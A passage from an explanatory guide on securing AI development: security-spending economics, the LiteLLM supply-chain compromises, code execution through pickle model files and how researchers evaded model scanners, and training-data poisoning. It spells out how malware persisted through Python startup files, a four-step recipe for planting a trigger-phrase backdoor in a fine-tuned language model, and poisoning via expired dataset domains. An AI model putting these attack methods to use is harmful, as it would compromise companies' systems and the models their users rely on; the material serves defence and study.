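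Choi's results assume that firms give more capable AI wider access to data and systems. The paper cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. This is consistent with the assumption, but as Choi acknowledges, it does not show that access grows with capability. A firm that gives each AI system only the access its task requires may avoid the effect entirely. The units in Choi's model are also abstract, so no firm can look up whether its own λθ is below 1.

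Attackers can change their behaviour too, which Gordon and Loeb left out. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), an attacker's spending on AI makes attacks more powerful and also weakens the defender's tools, for example by helping the attacker evade a detector. The more defence there is to weaken, the more the attacker gains from weakening it. Bono concludes that the best level of spending on defence is higher than it would be against an attacker who didn't respond.

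A company could gain more by connecting the monitoring of its systems than by buying a stronger tool for each one. Suppose a security team divides its attention equally among ten systems and learns nothing about the others from an attack on one. In Bono's model, the attacker's relative advantage before either side invests in AI is then ten times what it would be against a single system. If warnings from one system are half as useful on the others, the advantage falls to about 1.8 times, and if they are fully useful, it is the same as against a single system.

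Bono uses the same reasoning to argue that firms may spend too much on private defence and too little on shared defence. A firm that strengthens its own defences may just send the attacker to another firm, so it gains more than society does. Pooled warnings from many firms can reveal an attack campaign that none could see alone, but each contributor gets only part of the benefit and so contributes too little. Bono did not derive this conclusion from a formal model of many defenders, so it supports a policy less strongly than the single-firm results do.

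Private defence can divert harm to others even when, as in the worked case, the firm spends too little on its own security. A criminal looking for any company with saleable data can easily move to the next one, while a state that wants one developer's weights probably has no substitute. In the second case, private defence diverts little harm, and the harm a breach does to outsiders matters more.

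### Deciding despite poor estimates

All these models need numbers that firms mostly don't have. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or of its success, and that very large losses are particularly hard to estimate.

The loss from stolen weights depends on who took them, whether they can run them at scale, and whether they use them to compete or to hurt people. The reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 doesn't measure what its theft would have cost OpenAI, because the company would still have had its own copy. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their economic model because it assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes. A frontier developer that fears a catastrophic misuse of its weights should therefore not use their formula to decide whether to protect them. It could instead choose a target security level and then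 look for the cheapest combination of controls that reaches it.

The effect of a control is just as uncertain, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* offers no sure way to measure it. In the worked case, if the first million dollars would cut the breach probability by only a fifth (α = 0.25), the best spending falls from $1.45 million to $0.9 million. If the first million would cut it by four-fifths (α = 4), the best spending also falls, to about $1 million, because the firm needs to buy less. A reasonable budget is poor evidence that a firm is well protected, since similar spending leaves a breach probability of about 24% in the first case and 6% in the second.

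The answer is more sensitive to v. The next table repeats the worked case with three values of v, keeping α = 1 per $1 million. The last two columns show the gain minus the $4 million cost of a delayed launch.

| v | Best spending for the firm | Breach probability afterwards | Firm's net gain | Best spending counting customers | Firm's result with delay | Joint result with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
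| 0.1 | $0.41m | 7% | $0.17m | $1.8m | −$3.8m | −$0.7m |
| 0.3 | $1.45m | 12% | $2.1m | $3.9m | −$1.9m | +$11.2m |
| 0.5 | $2.2m | 16% | $4.7m | $5.3m | +$0.7m | +$24.4m |

Leaving the delay aside, the team can approve the first $400,000 at once despite this range, since that much is worthwhile at all three values of v. It can also choose the middle budget of $1.45 million with little risk of regret. That budget would cost the firm about $0.44 million more than the ideal choice if v is 0.1, and about $0.2 million more if v is 0.5. Spending nothing would cost it $4.7 million more than the ideal choice if v is 0.5.

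A firm with several assets also has to divide the budget among them. *Investing in Cybersecurity* suggests estimating each asset's value and vulnerability roughly, then allocating money in steps of $1 million for as long as each step saves at least what it costs. Ranking assets by vulnerability alone can misallocate the budget. In the guide's invented example, a $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million. Another of the same value with an 80% chance gets less, because each million is assumed to reduce its risk more, so further spending stops being worthwhile sooner.

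The team should estimate the cost of controls that delay the launch separately from the cost of those that don't, because a firm that lumps them together may reject cheap improvements along with expensive ones. In the worked case, the delay is worth it for the firm only if v is above 45%, but it is worth it for the firm and its customers combined if v is above about 11%. The team therefore doesn't need to settle whether v is 20% or 40%, because at either value the firm loses money by waiting and its customers gain more than the firm loses.

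## Controlling software dependencies and release pipelines

Outside developers wrote most of the code on a typical training machine. The company with the bank's letters might write a few thousand lines itself and install dozens of packages. Each package can usually access whatever the engineer who installed it can, so a criminal can get to the letters by tampering with something the company downloads. The controls against this are cheap, and their main drawback is delay. In October 2026, a project called LiteLLM released malware a few days after relaxing one of these controls to publish faster.

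### How a package gets to run

To install a package, an engineer gives its name to pip, Python's standard installer. Pip looks up the name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish, and takes the newest compatible version unless the engineer specifies another. It then fetches the packages that this one requires, and the packages those require. A request for one package may therefore bring in thirty, each with its own maintainers.

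A Python package's code can run when pip installs the package, when a program imports it, or when Python starts. Some packages come as source code, and pip runs their build scripts during installation. Others come as wheels, ready-made archives that pip only unpacks, and their code runs when a program imports them. A wheel can also put startup files in Python's library folder. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) explains that Python executes certain lines in .pth files when it starts, then tries to load a file called sitecustomize. Code in either place runs every time Python starts in that environment, even if no program uses the package.

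Many teams download a container image, which packs a program with all the software it needs. They often request it by a tag such as "latest", and the publisher can move that tag to a new image at any time. A server may therefore run different software after it restarts.

Attackers have used several routes into this process. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. The machine learning framework PyTorch hosted a package with the same name on its own site, but pip fetched the public one for people installing PyTorch's nightly test versions, so the attacker didn't need to break into PyTorch. In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build scripts of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, and put a cryptocurrency miner into its official releases. They then published two more malicious versions with an old upload token that nobody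 had revoked.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models from different providers. It often stores the company's keys to all those providers, which makes it attractive to thieves. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* puts its downloads at 92 million a month.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated scripts that build and publish each version. According to Trend Micro (2026), an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's build system in late February 2026. Aqua began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and admitted that the attackers might have seen the new ones. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76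 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's ready-made scanning step. Projects that requested the scanner by one of those 76 tags got a program that stole credentials.

Attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token and released two malicious versions on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* names Trivy as the probable origin. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway, while the malware in version 1.82.8 also ran whenever Python started. A mistake in version 1.82.8 exposed the attack. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, each Python process launched another until one user's machine ran out of memory and he investigated.

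Users could not rely on the project's page for a warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public report of the problem as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the project author's accounts.

LiteLLM then replaced keys, deleted about 6,000 code branches and pinned build steps to specific versions, according to its *Security Townhall Updates*. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, its chief executive, Dholakia, described a new pipeline that ran scans in isolated environments, kept release credentials in a separate repository, signed container images and published to PyPI without long-lived credentials. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

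The second attack started with a key that LiteLLM already knew it had exposed. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's root-cause analysis. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but "key revocation did not occur for the master key." On 10 October, an attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the site that hosts LiteLLM's code. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the organisation's owner and gave full control of every repository.

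With that control, the attacker ran build jobs that extracted two more engineers' tokens. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, in words quoted by Tech Trenches, "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases." On 21 October the attacker triggered the release of version 1.107.0 with one stolen token and approved it with another. A third account deleted the workflow records, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

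The malicious package was on PyPI for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. On Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, four tags pointed to infected images for 154 minutes. The malware collected cloud keys, passwords saved in browsers and the login files of AI coding tools. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz also saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models they gave access to.

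LiteLLM (2026) warned that parts of its early updates about the stolen tokens were wrong and replaced them with the analysis published on 23 October. LiteLLM had first believed that the attacker copied the tokens from the logs of an internal deployment open to the internet, and Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both repeated this. A team that acted only on that explanation would have cleaned its logs but overlooked its forgotten keys. Logs still need protection, though, because LiteLLM has seen the coding assistant Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in text that a gateway may record.

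### Controls for the company that installs packages

A company first needs a list of every package and image on its machines, including packages installed because others require them. The list doesn't block attacks, but it quickly shows whether one affects the company. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the AI company Mistral's package. LiteLLM could tell its users that they were safe because it calls Mistral's service directly and does not install that package.

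The software inventory has to identify the exact files. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that in October, a company whose records listed only "latest" could not tell from them which image had started. The records should include each image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Software can produce the inventory automatically, so the main effort is making sure that it runs at every build and also covers laptops and forgotten experiments.

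**Pinned versions with hashes.** Pinning a package means specifying its exact version. A lock file does this for all of a project's packages and adds a hash, or fingerprint of the contents, for every permitted file. Pip can then reject any file whose hash isn't listed. A company whose lock file specified version 1.106.2 would have kept installing that version throughout the October attack. In March, LiteLLM's official container image was not infected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

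Hashes protect against an attacker who uploads a package to the wrong index under the real package's name and version number, as in the torchtriton attack, because the attacker cannot make different contents produce the same hash. Container digests give the same protection when a tag is moved to a different image. Even the tag "main-stable" led to malware on 21 October.

If a company doesn't pin its package versions, its exposure to a compromised release depends on when its machines install. A machine that installs the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time has a 7% chance of hitting a given 104-minute window. With 20 machines installing at independent times, the chance that at least one hits it is 78%, and one is enough to lose a shared cloud key. At 92 million downloads a month, PyPI would deliver about 220,000 copies of LiteLLM in an average 104 minutes. The 49,000 downloads are roughly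 a fifth of that, so most users were apparently more careful or luckier. Neither download figure is a count of companies, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

Pinned software gets old, and its known weaknesses remain until someone updates it. Pinning also doesn't help a team judge the next version. A team that updated its lock file at noon UTC on 21 October could have recorded the malware's hash as the approved one.

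The company can keep a private mirror of approved packages and let its machines install only from there. A package on PyPI with a misleading name then has no effect, since the machines don't install from PyPI. The machines also need far less internet access, which would have hindered the October malware because it had to send the data it stole to an outside address. The security team can withdraw a bad version from every machine at once.

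A mirror that copies every new release automatically would have copied version 1.107.0, and might have kept supplying it after PyPI removed it. The protection comes from having someone decide which releases to include. The main drawbacks are the time this takes and the frustration of researchers who want to try a new package right away. The mirror is also a valuable target, since whoever controls it can send software to every training machine.

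Many attacks are discovered quickly, so a company can set a waiting period and refuse any release less than, say, seven days old. Several security firms spotted the October malware within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid. PyPI removed it the same day, as it had the March versions, so even a one-day wait would have blocked both attacks.

Waiting to install new releases works only if someone else finds the malware in time. Firms that scan new packages caught October's malware in time, but March's was first discovered largely because the attackers made a programming error. A seven-day wait would miss malicious code that stayed inactive for a month.

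The rule also delays urgent fixes. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the part of its gateway that checks users' keys, which let an attacker insert database commands into a request. A company with a strict seven-day rule would have remained vulnerable for up to a week after the fix came out. LiteLLM now argues that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a published fix to work out an attack. It has announced a private registry that will distribute fixes for the most serious flaws before it makes them public.

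A sensible rule therefore lets a named person approve urgent fixes early. That person should compare the new package with the old one, not just read the project's public source code. In October, the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, and only the files that users downloaded contained the malware.

### Controls for the project that publishes them

A company that releases its own packages or models has to protect its pipeline as well.

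**Short-lived credentials.** A project that uses PyPI's Trusted Publishing stores no upload token, so malware like the March version of Trivy has no permanent publishing token to steal. When the project's release workflow runs, PyPI checks that the request comes from the project's registered workflow and issues a token that expires within minutes. The project has to set this up and then depends on the company that runs the workflow, but these drawbacks are small.

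LiteLLM had this protection in October, but it failed because the attacker could run the registered workflow, so PyPI had no reason to refuse the request. Short-lived credentials would have been more useful earlier in the attack. The agent platform could have worked with a token that only allowed it to propose changes. The master key had been public for 136 days when the attacker used it, so a 90-day expiry would have disabled it by late August even though nobody revoked it. However, a service whose key expires can stop working if somebody forgets to renew it.

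Two-person approval requires one engineer to trigger a release and another to approve it, so a single dishonest employee or stolen account isn't enough to publish malware. The October release appeared to satisfy this rule because GitHub recorded two engineers' accounts, but the attacker controlled both.

The value of a second approver depends on whether the two accounts are really separate. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If a thief who gets either account can use it to reach the other, the chance is nearly 10%, about twice that with one approver. LiteLLM said that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls, but the owner's token gave the attacker a way to get the other two engineers' tokens, so those controls were less independent than they looked.

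The older rule would probably have done better, because a copied token doesn't let the attacker act from a particular laptop. But it might not have stopped the attack. IT-Administrator reports that the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the protection on a code branch, and someone with that much control might have changed the approval rule too. The rule needs to be kept where no single account can change it.

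Requiring a particular person to approve releases on a particular machine is slow, especially for a project that wants to send customers fixes every day. LiteLLM relaxed this rule for that reason. It could have kept more of the protection by letting more people approve releases while requiring each approver to touch a physical security key every time. Any temporary exception should also have an end date, and LiteLLM should have checked for exposed credentials before making one.

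**Provenance attestations.** SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how much a user can trust a provenance attestation, the signed record of a file's origin. At build level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the build scripts. Sigstore is a free service for making the signatures. A workflow proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the file and adds an entry to a public log. This is called keyless signing because the project has no permanent key to protect.

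These tools stop someone from altering a file after the build or publishing one from an unknown machine, but they don't show that the file is safe. According to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*, a valid signature on one of its current images shows that the project's release workflow on GitHub produced the image. In October the attacker changed the workflow and ran it, so LiteLLM's own pipeline, in the project's words, "built, signed and published" the malware. LiteLLM was still signing images with a stored key at the time, but keyless signing would probably have made no difference. Signatures on model files have the same limitation.

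The container image's build record gave its source as a repository owned by "Berri-AI", while the real one belongs to "BerriAI". A person could easily miss the hyphen, but a program that compared the recorded source with the expected name would have rejected the image. A more careful attacker could have passed this check by using the owner's token to put the malware in the genuine repository, but other developers would then have had a chance of finding it there.

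Each user has to decide which workflow and repository to accept, and keep that decision up to date. LiteLLM changed its signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing on 15 November. The command that checks the older signatures doesn't work on the new releases, so an automatic check written in September needed two changes within a month. LiteLLM also tells users to trust signatures made with the pre-October key only on images published before version 1.107.0, so a user with an old image needs to know when it was published as well as whether its signature is valid.

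### Cleaning up after a malicious package

Anyone who installed version 1.107.0 or started one of the infected images should assume that the attacker has every secret the machine could reach. The clean-up has to happen in a particular order, because the malware runs whenever Python does. Even asking pip which version is installed would start it again. The steps below follow LiteLLM's advice as IT-Administrator and Menow report it:

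1. Find the affected machines from installation times and image digests, without starting Python on them. The malware's files include cook.pth and sitecustomize.py, but their absence does not prove that a machine is clean.
2. Delete the malicious files directly from the command line and stop the background process, which checks every hour for more code to run.
3. Rebuild the environment or image from a clean base with a known good version. At the time of the attack this was 1.106.2.
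4. Revoke and replace every credential the machine could reach, including cloud roles, AI providers' keys, the gateway's own keys and the database password.
5. Search the cloud provider's records for any use of the old credentials.

If a team stops after the third step, its software is clean but the attacker can still log in. The malware sends copies of the keys elsewhere, and those copies work until whoever issued the keys cancels them. The copies can also circulate for a long time. Help Net Security reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Any key in that archive that its owner hadn't replaced in those five months could still have been useful to a thief, for instance to run AI models at the owner's expense.

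Replacing keys too early also fails, because malware that is still running can steal the new ones. Creating a new key is not enough if the old one keeps working. Aqua's incomplete replacement of its credentials in March let the attackers back into Trivy, and from there into LiteLLM. After October, LiteLLM said it was revoking every token for every internal system and outside supplier. A team can check each revocation by trying to log in with the old key. If LiteLLM had done this with its master key in May, the team would have learned that the key still worked more than four months before the attacker used it.

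## Loading models made by others

A company that starts from a model trained by someone else has to open a stranger's file, even if all its software packages are trustworthy. In some formats, opening the file can run code that the stranger put in it. Engineers can avoid most of this danger by choosing a different format, but many libraries and older models still depend on the dangerous ones.

### How a pickle file runs code

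Pickle is Python's built-in method of storing objects. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small program called a virtual machine carries out one at a time. Most of the instructions are harmless, like creating a number or adding an item to a list. The virtual machine keeps its intermediate results on a stack, and the object on top at the end is the loaded model.

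Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call it. A library may need this to rebuild its models, for example to call its own function for reading weights from a separate file. But the virtual machine doesn't check that a function has anything to do with models, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating system commands while the model is loading. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing.

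Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Pickle spread anyway because it can store almost any Python object, and PyTorch adopted it for saving models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two teams identified pickle files differently, but the gap suggests that new publishers are moving away from the format. The older models are still available, and the new pickle files include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

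### What a safer format leaves open

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights as plain numbers, plus metadata such as their names and shapes. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, and independent auditors have reviewed it. If a company can get a model in this format, opening the weights should not run any code from the file.

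The weights are not usable, however, without code that defines the model's architecture. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) points out that code from an unverified source brings back the original risk. The code for a common architecture comes from an established library that the company has already pinned, but the publisher of a model with an unusual architecture may supply its own Python files, and running them is as dangerous as loading a pickle. PyTorch Hub is designed to download a repository and run its loading code, and it does so without any automatic security scan.

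A repository can also contain both formats. Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model, and people who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings. The engineer therefore has to check which files the library will open.

Other formats are designed to store the whole model without pickle, which leaves more room for mistakes in the loading software. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras, a machine learning framework, and Skops, a tool for saving models. Each let a crafted file run code. Both products describe a model in JSON, a text format for data, then turn the description back into Python objects. Most of the flaws were in that second step. Developers have since fixed all six, but users have to update to get the fixes, and some Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than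 most newer ones.

Keras has a setting called safe_mode, which is meant to block unsafe code. Researchers found that Keras silently ignored it for files in an older format. Google's security team told them not to rely on safe_mode as a security boundary, although the Keras developers later extended it to the older files. In a survey of 53 practitioners, 44 worried about a file running code when they saw an example with safe_mode off, and only eight did when it was on. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the setting's reassuring name apparently had a large effect on how safe respondents thought the file was.

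No file format protects against a backdoor in the weights. Someone can train a model on poisoned data and publish it as safetensors. It will load without running any hidden code, but the backdoor will still be there.

### Scanners, restricted loaders and PickleBall

Some models exist only as pickle files. Model scanners usually check the functions that such a file imports against a list of dangerous ones, so they miss harmful functions that aren't on the list. A restricted loader refuses every function that isn't on a list of permitted ones, including harmless functions that nobody thought to add.

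PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15% contained a model this loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep such models working, so an engineer who loads a model through one of them loses the protection, perhaps without realising it.

PickleBall, the tool Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It works as follows:

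1. The engineer specifies the library and the type of model that the file should contain.
2. PickleBall reads the library's source code to find what such a model is made of, then what those parts are made of, and so on.
3. It produces one list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For one popular text library, the lists had 1,087 and 61 entries.
4. When the model loads, PickleBall replaces any forbidden import with a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it.

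The dummy objects let a model load even if it contains something that PickleBall's lists don't cover and nobody needs, such as a leftover training record. Making the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading slowed by a median of less than 2%.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. ModelScan is a conventional scanner. ModelTracer runs the model file and monitors which operating system functions it calls, so it needs an isolated machine.

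| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (94%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 (62%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (80%) |

PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones. Its usefulness depends heavily on the library a model comes from. Of the 51 benign models it rejected, 44 belonged to the YOLO family of image-recognition models. Another 76 benign models came from a single library, and both PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader loaded all of them. Without those 76, PickleBall loaded 71% of the benign models and PyTorch's loader 46%.

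The perfect blocking rate also needs some caution, because nearly all the malicious models came from earlier searches of Hugging Face and so represent attacks people already knew about. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 malicious models and concluded it was harmless. An attacker might also do damage by combining permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall. The tool isn't fully automatic either, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before it could analyse them.

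### How researchers got past the defences

Real attackers can try their files on a public scanner before uploading them. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, did much the same with four scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses. They looked for weaknesses in three areas:

- **Packaging.** Machine learning libraries unpack various archives and compressed files to reach a pickle inside. The team found 22 such loading routes in five libraries and put an obvious attack in each. All four scanners missed it in 19 of them.
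- **Errors.** The team found nine ways to make a scanner fail while reading a file that would still load. Seven worked against all four scanners.
- **Functions.** The team collected 133 functions that could help an attacker but were mostly absent from the scanners' lists. The best scanner missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

Protect AI, which makes one of the scanners, has since updated it in response to some of these findings. NVIDIA fixed one unsafe loading route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed work on another because it could not fix that one without making the software unusable.

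Restricted loaders handle unfamiliar functions much better than scanners do. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested 57 attack files based on functions from Liu and colleagues' work. PyTorch's loader rejected all 57, while the scanner PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none.

Pradhan and colleagues also devised three attacks and tested them on ten scanners and four model hubs. They inserted each attack into 1,000 harmless models, then ran five open-source tools on these and on 3,000 untouched models. The tests missed the strongest attack 63% of the time, but results varied widely by tool. Fickling, which permits only a short list of functions, flagged every malicious file but also 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless ones. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged nothing. PyTorch's loader stopped every file containing the two weaker attacks, but only 39 of the 1,000 containing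 the strongest.

The strongest attack also requires the victim to install a tampered package, which alters a component that the loader trusts. A malicious package can already run code by itself, before the victim opens the model, so the result is a weaker objection to restricted loading than the 63% suggests. It does show why a company should check any package that a model's instructions require as carefully as it checks the model.

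On Hugging Face, five scanners inspected sample files. None flagged the strongest attack, though one marked the other two attacks as suspicious. We can learn little about how well scanners work from the other three hubs, because ModelScope and GitHub had no model scanner and OpenCSG's did not scan the upload.

A model file can receive a favourable label even when no scanner was able to check it. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found. Hugging Face labelled two files in the Skops format "Safe", although none of its scanners supports that format. One scanner had reported "No issue" instead of reporting that it could not check the file.

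### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a hub holds a million model files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and they assume better performance than most of the scanners above achieve.

The scanner flags 95 malicious files and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged files is malicious. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each file, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. Perfect detection would find only five more malicious files. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of flagged files to about 1,100, of which roughly one in 12 would be malicious.

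Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular new repositories and found all of them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used a function attackers also use. Hugging Face had marked another 2,998 of the 8,859 scanned files "caution". Liu and colleagues expect users who see many such warnings to stop reading them.

For the same reason, the number of alarms is a poor measure of the number of attacks. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but not all of those models necessarily contained an attack.

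DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, tries to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses a suspicious function. It lets the machine learning library unpack the file as usual, which avoids many of the packaging problems Liu and colleagues found. It then simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, keeps the steps that matter for security and uses a language model to judge whether they look like an attack. Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. Each error rate below covers only the files that the tool managed to scan.

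| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, the hub in the example would still flag about 7,000 harmless files. DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious models with GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, but classified every file correctly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt in a preliminary test, but that is too little evidence to rely on.

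A company can respond to alarms more simply than a hub can. If a company opens 50 outside models a year, a scanner with a 1% false alarm rate will wrongly flag one about every two years. The company can then choose another model or format without working out whether the flagged file is malicious.

A clean result is harder to use. In the example, it reduces the chance that a file is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. But if attackers use functions like those Liu and colleagues collected, and the scanner misses 89% of them, the chance falls only to about one in 11,000. The company should therefore still treat a pickle file that passed the scan as untrusted code.

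### A procedure for outside models

Before an outside model gets anywhere near the bank's letters, the company can take it through five steps:

1. Choose a format that contains no code, preferably safetensors, and an architecture that an established library already defines. Set the library to open that file, and reject any extra Python files unless someone has reviewed them.
2. Fix the exact revision. Hugging Face keeps models in Git repositories, where every saved version has its own identifier. Record that identifier and a hash of each file, so that a later upload cannot silently replace what the team checked.
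3. Scan every file in the repository, including small ones such as training settings. Count a crash, an unsupported format or a missing result as a failed scan.
4. If the model exists only as a pickle, convert it in a sandbox that has no credentials, customer data or network connection. If it can't be converted, keep running it in a sandbox.
5. Test the model's behaviour on examples with known answers before giving it real work.

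The fourth step takes the most care, because converting a pickle normally means loading it. The engineer first downloads the model and the pinned libraries, then moves them to a disposable virtual machine and disconnects it from the network. Even there, the engineer should try a restricted loader first. If the loader blocks the file, the engineer can check the library's source code to see whether the model needs the forbidden function. Kellas and colleagues did this by hand for one popular text model and confirmed that it was harmless, but they thought it was too much work for every user to repeat for every model.

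Once the model has loaded, the engineer saves its weights as safetensors and checks that the converted model produces the same outputs as the original. The engineer copies only the safetensors file out of the virtual machine, then deletes the machine. Conversion is better suited to a sandbox than most machine learning experiments are, because it needs neither real training data nor internet access.

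If a model can't be converted, the company can run it permanently on a separate machine that receives one letter at a time, returns a topic and cannot open any other connection. Malicious code in the file could still read those letters and return wrong topics, but it would have no cloud key to steal and no easy way to send the letters out. For a bank's confidential letters, choosing another model is probably cheaper.

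Conversion removes code from the file but leaves any backdoor in the weights. The company should therefore run the converted model on a few hundred letters that its staff have already sorted, and repeat the test whenever it changes the revision. This will catch a model that is broken or much worse than its publisher claimed. It probably won't catch one that misbehaves only when a letter contains a particular phrase, so the company also needs to know who trained the model and on what data.

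## Protecting training data and recording where models come from

When a particular phrase makes a model misbehave, the cause is often data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's systems if the developer collects examples from sources that anyone can write to.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) contains a simple example. A developer fine-tunes a small language model to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker could poison it in four steps:

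1. Choose a trigger that ordinary users won't type. The example uses "Quartz ledger:".
2. Put the trigger in front of some training questions and change their answers to agree with whatever the user suggested.
3. Wait for the developer to train on the altered set. The model learns both rules, because training adjusts its weights to reproduce every example.
4. Send the finished model a question that contains the trigger.

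With the trigger, the model agrees that the capital is Quito. Without it, the model still answers about 88% of test questions correctly, the same as before, so an accuracy test doesn't detect the attack. An attacker could use the same method to make a model file every bank letter containing a certain phrase as needing no reply.

Poisoned training data can come from the public web or from private data that insiders, suppliers or users can change. The company with the bank's letters is exposed to both, because somebody else trained its base model on web pages and the company fine-tuned that model on letters that outsiders wrote.

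### Buying part of a public dataset

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Each user downloads the pictures, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy an expired name and put different pictures at the old addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of poisoning ten datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets link to. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

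They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The team searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

Text from Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because dataset builders use snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot before anyone reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, although bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure.

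### How many documents an attacker needs

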